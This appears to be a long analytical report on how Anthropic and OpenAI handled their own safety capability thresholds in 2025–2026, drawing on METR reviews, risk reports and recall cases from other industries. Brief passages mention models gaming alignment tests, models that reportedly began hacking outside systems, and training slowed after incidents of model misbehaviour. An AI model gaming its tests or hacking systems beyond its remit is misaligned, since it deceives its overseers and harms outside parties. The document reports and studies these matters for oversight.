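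*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, examined eight earlier promises that 16 companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The researchers scored what each company had publicly disclosed about keeping its promises. The average score was a little over 50 percent, and OpenAI had the highest at 83 percent. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

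The first study measured the quality of documents and the second measured public disclosures. Neither observed a company deciding whether one of its own models had crossed a threshold, so a score in either study is limited evidence of how a company behaves. A company that protects its models well but keeps the details from potential thieves would score badly on disclosure. A high score doesn't prove good conduct either, since companies don't always follow detailed rules. GM was subject to a detailed federal rule on defects throughout the years it failed to recall its ignition switches.

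## What AI companies did as their thresholds came near

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced several decisions about whether their own models had reached a capability threshold. In each case, people inside the company assessed the evidence, reached a finding, and then either held something back or carried on. There are too few decisions to calculate a rate. For Anthropic's automated-research threshold, METR saw some private evidence and published reviews of two of the company's assessments. Outsiders rarely get this kind of access while a carmaker is still deciding whether to recall a car.

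### Safeguards adopted in doubt

Anthropic first applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it had not established that the model had passed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. But it could not clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. It kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, under the lower level of safeguards.

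Since October 2024, according to the policy's record of changes, Anthropic had needed to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, so any doubt counted against the company. Before then, the policy had relied on tests specified in advance.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), this was the first model the company treated as having High capability in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary.

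Neither company had to cancel a release. Both had safeguards ready, so the finding did them far less harm than a recall does to a carmaker. The decision model may explain why they could act while still in doubt. With the earlier figures, cutting the loss from stopping from 100 to 10 lowers the required belief from 55 percent to about 5.5 percent.

Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests and answers. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that summer that its classifiers had had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. It raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". Anthropic found and disclosed the failure itself, but the case shows that a company can make a cautious determination and still fail to provide all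 the protection that determination calls for.

### A survey of sixteen employees

The lower of Anthropic's two research thresholds, which concerned AI able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, was much harder to assess. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them.

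Anthropic's models already scored so well on most tests of independent work that the company could no longer tell from the results how close the models were to the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40 percent, they would have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked like a unanimous no. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting staff write in any percentage.

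Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then announced that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

One of the five had never directly said so. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent, some only after a follow-up, and one had not answered the question.

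Following up on only the unwelcome answers resembles the drug makers' practice of retesting only failed batches. The five may have misunderstood the question, and METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured them, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question and so underestimated the model, and Anthropic had no similar way to find out.

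The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. In the opening lines, Anthropic told staff that the survey would help it rule the next level of safeguards in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately. In a randomised trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The trial suggests that the impressions of Anthropic's staff were a poor basis for the decision, but not that the staff underestimated AI, since the programmers overestimated it.

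METR's other main objection was that the survey question was about the wrong event. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose what to study, research could become much faster without the model fully replacing a researcher. That acceleration is the danger the threshold is meant to detect.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated much of any dangerous field. Much of this evidence didn't exist when Anthropic made its determination. Anthropic probably reached the right answer, but by a method that might have given the same answer for a more dangerous model.

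The review also came late. METR began it on 6 March, almost a month after the determination, and finished on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it let METR publish the criticism without redactions. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer.

### "Less than two" or "about two"

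By the summer Anthropic had dropped the lower research threshold, leaving only the higher one, which a doubling of AI progress could meet. The company published its next risk report on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July. In it, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, though its best tests could no longer measure improvement.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, according to Zinner, but it thought AI had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then.

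The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in it was an acceleration of just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

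No available measure of AI progress could reliably distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2. In the policy's own example, doubled progress means an 81-fold gain in a year, while a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold.

Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", accurately reported its central estimate. But it would have been equally accurate if the factor were 1.2, and readers would draw a very different conclusion from that number. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The main weakness in August was therefore that Anthropic knew it was close to the threshold but did not tell the public how close.

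METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, though, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed it by then. This evidence doesn't show that the August finding was a missed trigger, but it isn't enough to treat the finding as correct.

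Anthropic's policy did not guarantee that an outsider would see the private figures. It required an outside review only if Anthropic itself found that a model had crossed the threshold, so if Anthropic had wrongly found that a model had not, the policy would not have required anyone outside to check that finding. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had been able to request a review since April but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR saw the private report because Anthropic had agreed to a wider study of how much AI was speeding up its research.

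### How fast Anthropic's models were improving

METR published that study on 5 November. Over about 11 weeks, a small team examined Anthropic's data on its computing power, staffing, employee surveys and the performance of its released and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

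METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (those with clear right answers). It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9, and a figure of 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, as in the policy's example, 1.1 would mean an 11-fold gain, 1.4 a 22-fold gain and 2.9 a gain of almost 600-fold. The threshold is 81-fold, well inside that range, so the measurement alone can't show whether Anthropic had reached it.

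METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that, in the public version, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable in a report about speeding up AI research, but the redactions leave readers dependent on METR's judgement. METR was at least able to say which conclusions rested on redacted material. It also noted that much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

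Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted version, drew a stronger conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. She compares the current pace of progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. If METR's central estimate is right, the pace has doubled by that measure, mainly because of AI.

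Anthropic's rule also compares the current pace with the pace the company would now expect without much help from AI, so the same estimates can meet one half of the test and fail the other. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Other factors account for the remaining 0.2, so the pace without AI would now be 1.2. The actual pace is only about 1.7 times that, and it would have to reach 2.4 to be double.

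Cotra also checks whether a doubling is believable by asking how much faster researchers would have to work. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In her simple model, labour and computing power matter equally:

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

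If computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, researchers must do four times as much work to double their output and nine times as much to triple it. New ideas also become harder to find as research advances, so Cotra's rough figure is ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

The match is encouraging but weak. METR had criticised Anthropic in the spring for relying on what staff believed about their own productivity, and the same objection applies when staff's answers support the opposite conclusion. Cotra's figure is also based on the assumption that progress has roughly doubled, so it shows only that the two claims are consistent, and both could still be too high.

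### The determination of 10 November

Anthropic made its formal finding in documents for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion. Zinner compared three versions of the filing and found that the account of the threshold changed each time.

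In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its research until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on the performance of its current models. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

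The admission of 2 November is the clearest evidence that Anthropic could be slow to observe what its own rule requires it to assess. Much of its evidence came from the performance of finished models, and the research behind a model is months old by the time the model is finished. Basing the decision on expected progress can avoid this delay.

The day before the determination, Anthropic had published a safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think this model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. This is compatible with the determination, which concerned where Anthropic expected its research to go rather than a single model. But the filing didn't specify which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR also lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish. Outsiders therefore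 could not check the forecast behind the finding.

It is unclear how far Anthropic acted unprompted. It had invited METR in, and METR had finished collecting evidence by late October. Anthropic reviewed METR's text for confidential information before publication, so it had probably seen the conclusions before it made the determination. It also had a legal reason to disclose, because investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of a prospectus. That risk discourages silence, much as the reporting penalties described by Kaplow and Shavell do. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the company may have been thinking mainly of its duty to investors.

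The determination did not require Anthropic to stop anything, and the company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model that the company concludes has crossed the threshold. Read strictly, the policy may not even have required a review for any existing model yet. The question should start to matter in practice by mid-February 2027, when the next risk report is due.

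Nine months earlier, a comparable finding would have had much more serious consequences, because Anthropic had not yet dropped what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls a "binary trigger" for halting training. The company made its first positive finding on this threshold only after removing that promise. This fits the decision model and Karnofsky's account of the pressure the old promise created. One case can't show that the milder consequences caused the finding, because the models had also improved a great deal in the meantime.

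### A delay that no threshold required

On 30 November, twenty days after the determination, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

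No rule required this. Anthropic's policy commits it to a delay only in the two situations involving competitors, and lets it be more cautious in any other. Amodei presented the company's actions as first steps towards the law he wanted, which would include speed limits on AI that improves itself and outside evaluators working inside companies. He still considered a general pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop".

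Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI, and it kept its pause on general releases until its filters against misuse improved. A release pause reduces a company's sales, while a training delay mostly makes it lose time to competitors. Both are more restrictive than anything the November determination required.

The delay surprised some readers of the company's earlier statements. After the first filing in October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down alone. A month later it did slow down alone, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

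Two or three days is about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. Delaying one large training run need not delay everything else, because staff can keep improving methods and use them when training starts. The forecast is uncertain, and it doesn't measure whatever Anthropic gains from six extra weeks of security work. But it suggests that an announced stop can have a much smaller effect than its length implies.

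The delay is evidence that an AI company will sometimes give something up for safety when no rule requires it. It is poor evidence about stop conditions, because outsiders had no way to predict it and could not have accused Anthropic of breaking a promise if training had begun in November. Anthropic also decides when the delay ends. Waymo similarly judged in June that its own software was ready for the freeway, before California took over that decision.

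### OpenAI rates its own model Critical

OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a much clearer stop condition. If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls strong enough for that level. OpenAI had not specified these when it adopted the rule, because no model was close to Critical.

OpenAI was already rewriting that framework when it rated GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced product, Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. Critical was the highest level the company had defined, and the finding was unwelcome, but the rating didn't end development of the Astra line. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available to the public by mid-November, so any halt to development after the rating lasted weeks at most.

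A short halt could still have complied with the 2025 rule, which allowed development to resume once OpenAI had specified adequate protection. OpenAI wrote that standard and judged whether it had met it, all while a model it wanted to sell was waiting. The FDA least trusts a drug maker to decide how many retests a failed batch needs when the maker is in a similar position.

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported results that it said supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), both broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. However, the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.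 OpenAI therefore seems to have been right about the models' capability, but a test with the safeguards off can't show whether it was also right that those safeguards made release acceptable.

### Accusations of broken promises

OpenAI had faced an accusation over a lower cybersecurity threshold earlier that year. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore a new California law, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The group said that a High rating required safeguards against the model itself behaving harmfully, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

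OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, Fortune reported that month. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity skills with the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. But OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on indirect tests.

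The dispute is about how two conditions fit together, much as California's disengagement counts depended on the meaning of the word "requires". OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence, chose the interpretation under which it had complied, and ran the tests that this interpretation depended on, though it may well have intended that reading all along. A court could settle the meaning under the California law, but could not have done so if the promise had been purely voluntary.

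Google's dispute was about disclosure. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual document describing its safety tests, and did not publish one until weeks later. That August, TIME reported that 60 British politicians had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking promises it made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

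Until Google published, nobody outside the company could tell whether the model had passed its tests or Google had not finished them. Google may have done all the testing it promised before the release, and late publication doesn't prove that a company missed a threshold.

The table lists the main decisions by date. The final entry has no threshold, because no rule called for the delay.

| Date | Company and model or risk | Main evidence | Who judged | What the company declared | What stopped |
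|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, biological and other weapons | Tests that could no longer rule out the danger | Anthropic | Threshold possibly reached; stronger safeguards needed | Nothing; release with ASL-3 safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, biology | No definitive evidence of the danger | OpenAI | High, as a precaution | Nothing; release with safeguards |
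| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | Indirect tests and expert opinion on the model's independence | OpenAI; the Midas Project disputed compliance | High, but without long-range independence | Nothing |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, automated research | Mainly a survey of 16 staff | Anthropic; METR later called the evidence inadequate but agreed the risk was very low | Threshold not crossed | Nothing |
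| August 2026 | Anthropic, models as of 15 July, automated research | Indicators of acceleration, one of which implied 1.97 | Anthropic; METR thought a crossing plausible | Acceleration below a factor of two | Nothing |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | Ability to find and exploit weaknesses in well-defended systems | OpenAI; the UK AI Security Institute later supported the rating | Critical | No lasting halt; a newer Astra model was public by mid-November |
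| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, future models, automated research | Forecasts that remain confidential, and the overall rate of progress | Anthropic, after METR's study | Threshold met | Nothing required |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic, next model | No incident; a wish to improve security and alignment | Anthropic | A voluntary delay | Start of training, for at least six weeks |

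## Whether the record of other industries carries over to AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI's seven threshold decisions are too few to show how often AI companies miss triggers, so any forecast has to lean on older industries. The argument for doing so has five steps:

1. In the older industries, firms often make costly findings against themselves late, or only under outside pressure.
2. They do so because stopping is expensive, the trigger is open to interpretation and the firm holds most of the evidence.
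3. AI companies are in the same position.
4. They also have weaker legal duties and face fewer outside checks.
5. We should therefore expect late or missed triggers at AI companies, unless something else offsets these pressures.

The comparison with carmakers holds if AI companies share whatever makes carmakers slow to rule against themselves, even if the two industries differ in other ways.

### Are firms usually late?

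The best-known delays are a biased sample. Investigators studied GM's ignition switch, for example, because people had died. Drug makers sent about nine in ten expedited reports on time, and carmakers began most recalls unprompted. Someone who trusts firms could conclude from the whole record that they are usually diligent and that the scandals are exceptions.

But firms lost almost nothing by sending the reports that arrived on time. The fairest sample of findings that are expensive for firms is the cancer drug uses that failed to confirm their early promise, because Gyawali and colleagues looked for every case. Makers voluntarily withdrew 11 of the 18 uses, typically more than a year and a half after the bad result and sometimes under pressure from the FDA. The other seven aren't all missed triggers, because some had a real scientific defence. Still, delay was common even though these cases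 weren't chosen for their notoriety.

The record therefore supports the claim about lateness for findings that would seriously disrupt an organization, but not for those that would disrupt it little. AI companies face both kinds. When Anthropic and OpenAI decided in 2025 that their models might help people make biological weapons, they had safeguards ready and still released the models. Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that AI was dramatically accelerating research could have meant a long pause. Judging by the older industries, we should expect AI companies to reach findings promptly when their safeguards are ready and late when they would have to stop.

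### Reluctance or confusion

Some of the delays came from confusion inside firms. GM's engineers misclassified the stalling, and Roche never evaluated about 80,000 reports that a patient-support programme had collected. A larger fine gives a reluctant firm a reason to act, but it helps much less when a firm's safety staff don't know the evidence exists. Such a firm needs better records and one person responsible for the decision.

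AI companies should suffer less from this kind of confusion when they decide whether they have reached a threshold. They watch only a handful of thresholds, while a carmaker has thousands of parts, and at Anthropic two named people make the final decision. AI companies can still lose track of their safeguards, as Anthropic did when it overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months.

Confusion and reluctance can also reinforce each other, because a firm that would lose money from a clear answer has little reason to seek one. Ford stopped fitting its suspect cameras at most factories about four months before it recalled the cars already sold. Ford may have wanted more evidence for a recall than for a change of parts, but general disorganisation would have slowed both decisions, so it doesn't explain the gap well on its own.

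At OpenAI, warnings seem to have reached people who could have acted on them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, better record-keeping wouldn't have solved the problem.

### Harm that hasn't happened yet

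A carmaker usually recalls a vehicle after parts have failed. A capability threshold concerns what a model could do, so an AI company can act before anyone is hurt. In principle, this gives AI companies an advantage over the older industries.

Many of the delays in other industries eventually ended because complaints kept arriving. Ford and Hyundai, for example, continued to receive warranty claims whatever their committees concluded. An AI company that underestimates a dangerous capability may receive no such complaints, because the capability does no damage until somebody uses it, and the first unmistakable evidence could be a catastrophe.

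The tests meant to supply the missing evidence are weakest for the newest dangers. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to game the test. Cotra also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Both companies were responding to events that had already occurred, much as carmakers do.

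Mowshowitz expects AI companies to follow the purpose of their thresholds more than the wording. He thinks a company will change a threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing if the model seems harmless, and will treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically hasn't. But he would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count.

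His forecast is reassuring about obvious dangers, which companies rarely need a formal threshold to recognise. The difficult cases are dangers that seem harmless to the people involved. The engineers who accepted damage to the space shuttle's O-rings also believed that they understood it and that the risk was acceptable.

### People who want the rule to work

Some AI companies have founders and staff who want their stop conditions to work. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company recently moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Williams and Freund add that staff can anonymously report possible breaches of Anthropic's policy, and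 many can read its unredacted risk reports. All of this makes it harder for the company to reach a dishonest finding or hide one.

Good intentions can also make a company less likely to stop. People who believe the world is safer with a careful company in the lead have a moral reason to conclude that their own company shouldn't stop. Amodei, for instance, argues against a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In the earlier decision model, a firm that stood to lose 100 by stopping and 182.5 by wrongly carrying on would stop if it thought the danger more than 55 percent likely. Suppose its managers add 100 to the loss from wrongly carrying on, because they care about the victims, and 100 to the loss from stopping, because they fear a reckless competitor. The firm would then stop only if it thought the danger more than 71 percent likely.

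A carmaker's engineers would struggle to persuade themselves that a recall endangers the public. Drug makers are closer to AI companies, since their staff may sincerely believe that patients would lose a useful medicine. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic also suggests that good intentions don't remove the pressure, because he felt it at a company where, he says, many people wanted to reduce the risk.

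Worried employees may also leave. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months and a former employee who resigned over safety spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. Someone who leaves can speak more freely but no longer has a say in the company's determinations.

### Would investors reward a company for stopping?

If investors reward caution, stopping costs an AI company less than the analogy with other industries assumes. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November the company announced that it had delayed training its next model, and its shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened. Merck's shares fell 27 percent on the day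 it withdrew rofecoxib.

The opening price of one newly listed company is weak evidence for this. Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown, but they could have raised the share price even without the delay. Investors may also have expected a six-week delay to cost very little.

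More importantly, Merck announced it was giving up a product, while Anthropic announced a delay that no incident or dangerous finding had prompted. We therefore can't infer from the rise how investors would react if Anthropic found its best model too dangerous to sell. Basu reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That suggests he thought public shareholders might make such decisions harder.

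### Are laws and outside evaluators filling the gap?

AI companies face more outside scrutiny than they did in 2023. Williams and Freund note that the companies' own frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to report regularly on catastrophic risk, so a developer that ignores its own threshold may now be breaking state law.

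California's law still leaves much of the wording to the developer. If a developer narrows its threshold, it has to follow the narrower version.

The federal measures are weaker. An order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release, according to the trade site PPC Land. In September six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Basu describes the accord as formalising self-regulation.

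Outside evaluators may do more in practice. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued a month earlier that such an arrangement couldn't work because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where auditors would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited.

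METR probably wasn't trying to please Anthropic. The best evidence is its published work, in which it called the company's evidence inadequate in the spring (METR, 2026) and questioned the company's August finding in November.

The terms of its reviews have also improved. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the larger November study, METR saw extensive private data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

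Gyges is still right about authority, because METR can criticise a determination but can't make one, whereas NHTSA can decide that a car has a safety defect and order a recall. AI companies therefore face weaker legal powers than carmakers do. But at least one of them now lets METR see evidence before the company has decided, while NHTSA often has to reconstruct a carmaker's deliberations afterwards.

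Better access helps auditors only if there is something definite to check. Cotra worries that plans for auditing AI companies are advancing faster than the science, because companies rarely make claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test, but it is much harder to check whether the company was right to call a risk low.

### The grey zone

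An AI company may be unable to show whether a model's risk is low or high. Karnofsky calls this the grey zone, and Anthropic calls it a "zone of ambiguity".

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model helps novices with a difficult laboratory task. It recruits 200 people and gives half of them the model. Twelve people succeed with the model and 8 succeed without it. The model seems to raise the success rate by 4 percentage points, but with groups this small, the plausible effect ranges from a decrease of about 4 points to an increase of about 12. If the company regards an increase below 2 points as safe and one above 10 as dangerous, the result is compatible with both.

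The company would need about 1,700 people in each group to shrink the margin of error from 8 points to 2. It would probably have a newer model by the time it had recruited them and finished the trial. A company testing in good faith can therefore remain unsure for a long time whether its stop condition has been met. Anthropic had been in this position on biological weapons risk for more than nine months when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

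When the evidence can't settle whether the risk is high or low, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The company can't go ahead if it has to show that the risk is low, but it can if its critics have to show that the risk is high. Both arrangements exist in the older industries. A drug maker must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but once the FDA has approved the drug, it needs grounds to withdraw approval. An American carmaker can sell a new model without the government's approval, and NHTSA has to establish a defect to force a recall.

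One good reason to put the burden of proof on the company is that it has the model, the records and the money for further tests, while much of the harm would fall on other people. Another is that the company has a reason to pay for better evidence if uncertainty prevents a release. When uncertainty permits a release, the company may do better by not finding out. Merck, for example, could keep selling rofecoxib for four years while people disputed what its first worrying trial meant.

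But it may be impossible to prove that a model is safe. A new prompt or tool might always bring out a capability that earlier tests missed, and a company that can't meet a standard has little reason to gather evidence toward meeting it. Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old requirements had begun to distort its assessments in this way. If only one company accepted the burden of proving safety, it might also stop while less careful competitors carried on.

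These objections are reasons not to demand certainty, or to demand it of only one company. They don't show that the public should bear the risk whenever the evidence is unclear. A more workable rule would keep the burden of proof on the company but adjust the standard of proof to how disruptive the precaution is. Reasonable doubt should be enough to require safeguards that are ready and easy to adopt, which is how Anthropic acted in May 2025. A pause of several years would need stronger evidence. The risk that competitors will be careless is a reason to apply the same burden to every company.

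### Most of the evidence comes from one company

The AI record so far roughly fits the pattern in older industries. Anthropic and OpenAI both made cautious findings about biology when their safeguards were ready, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it found that it had met its research threshold. OpenAI's Critical rating fits less well, because the company's 2025 framework called for halting development at that level, though any halt was short.

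Seven decisions are too few to settle the question, because a company that misjudged one threshold in four would still get seven in a row right about 13 percent of the time. Outsiders also can't be confident that all seven were right, since METR and Anthropic's researchers remained unsure about the July models.

The sample also covers only two companies. Twelve have published safety frameworks, but four of the seven decisions were Anthropic's and three were OpenAI's. Anthropic also supplied much of the evidence against itself. It disclosed the gap in its classifiers and let METR publish the criticism of its staff survey. In its August report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. When Williams and Freund reviewed the new policy in early 2026, they knew of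 no other leading AI company that gave such structured explanations of its decisions to proceed. By contrast, a newspaper made public the allegation that OpenAI's executives ignored warnings.

Suppose two companies each make ten mistakes in assessing their models. One publishes long reports and lets in outside reviewers, who find eight of its mistakes. The other publishes a short summary, and outsiders find one. The more open company looks eight times worse, although the two are equally careless. If customers, journalists and regulators punish it for that, both companies learn to publish less. Becton Dickinson had a similar problem with its medical devices, if its late reports did come from searching its old records when its competitors never searched theirs.

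Openness doesn't prove that a company is candid about everything. Anthropic decides what to redact, and Brinsa reports that its public account of its research speed in August was more definite than its private one. Williams and Freund describe the company as still "grading its own homework".

Anthropic's known mistakes show how an assessment can go wrong even at a company with a written policy, a responsible official and outside reviewers. They can't show that Anthropic assesses its models worse than other companies do. Companies that publish less have the same commercial reasons to delay concluding that they have met their own stop conditions, and fewer outsiders could notice if they did.

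## Arrangements that reduce reliance on the firm's own judgement

Outsiders can catch a missed trigger only if evidence of it reaches them without the firm's help. Car owners' complaints to NHTSA can provide such evidence, as they did before Ford's camera recall, and so can doctors' reports to the FDA.

A second source of reports also helps with the denominator problem. Suppose a robotaxi company reports 80 occasions in a year when its cars blocked traffic. Police and members of the public report 50, of which 40 are also on the company's list. The company reported 40 of the 50 blockages that other people noticed, or 80 percent. If it was equally good at reporting the rest, its 80 reports are 80 percent of the total, so there were about 100 blockages. The two lists together contain 90, so about ten went unreported.

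This estimate is reliable only if the two lists are independent. The public mostly notices obvious blockages, which the company is also likely to catch, so the number that both missed is probably higher than ten.

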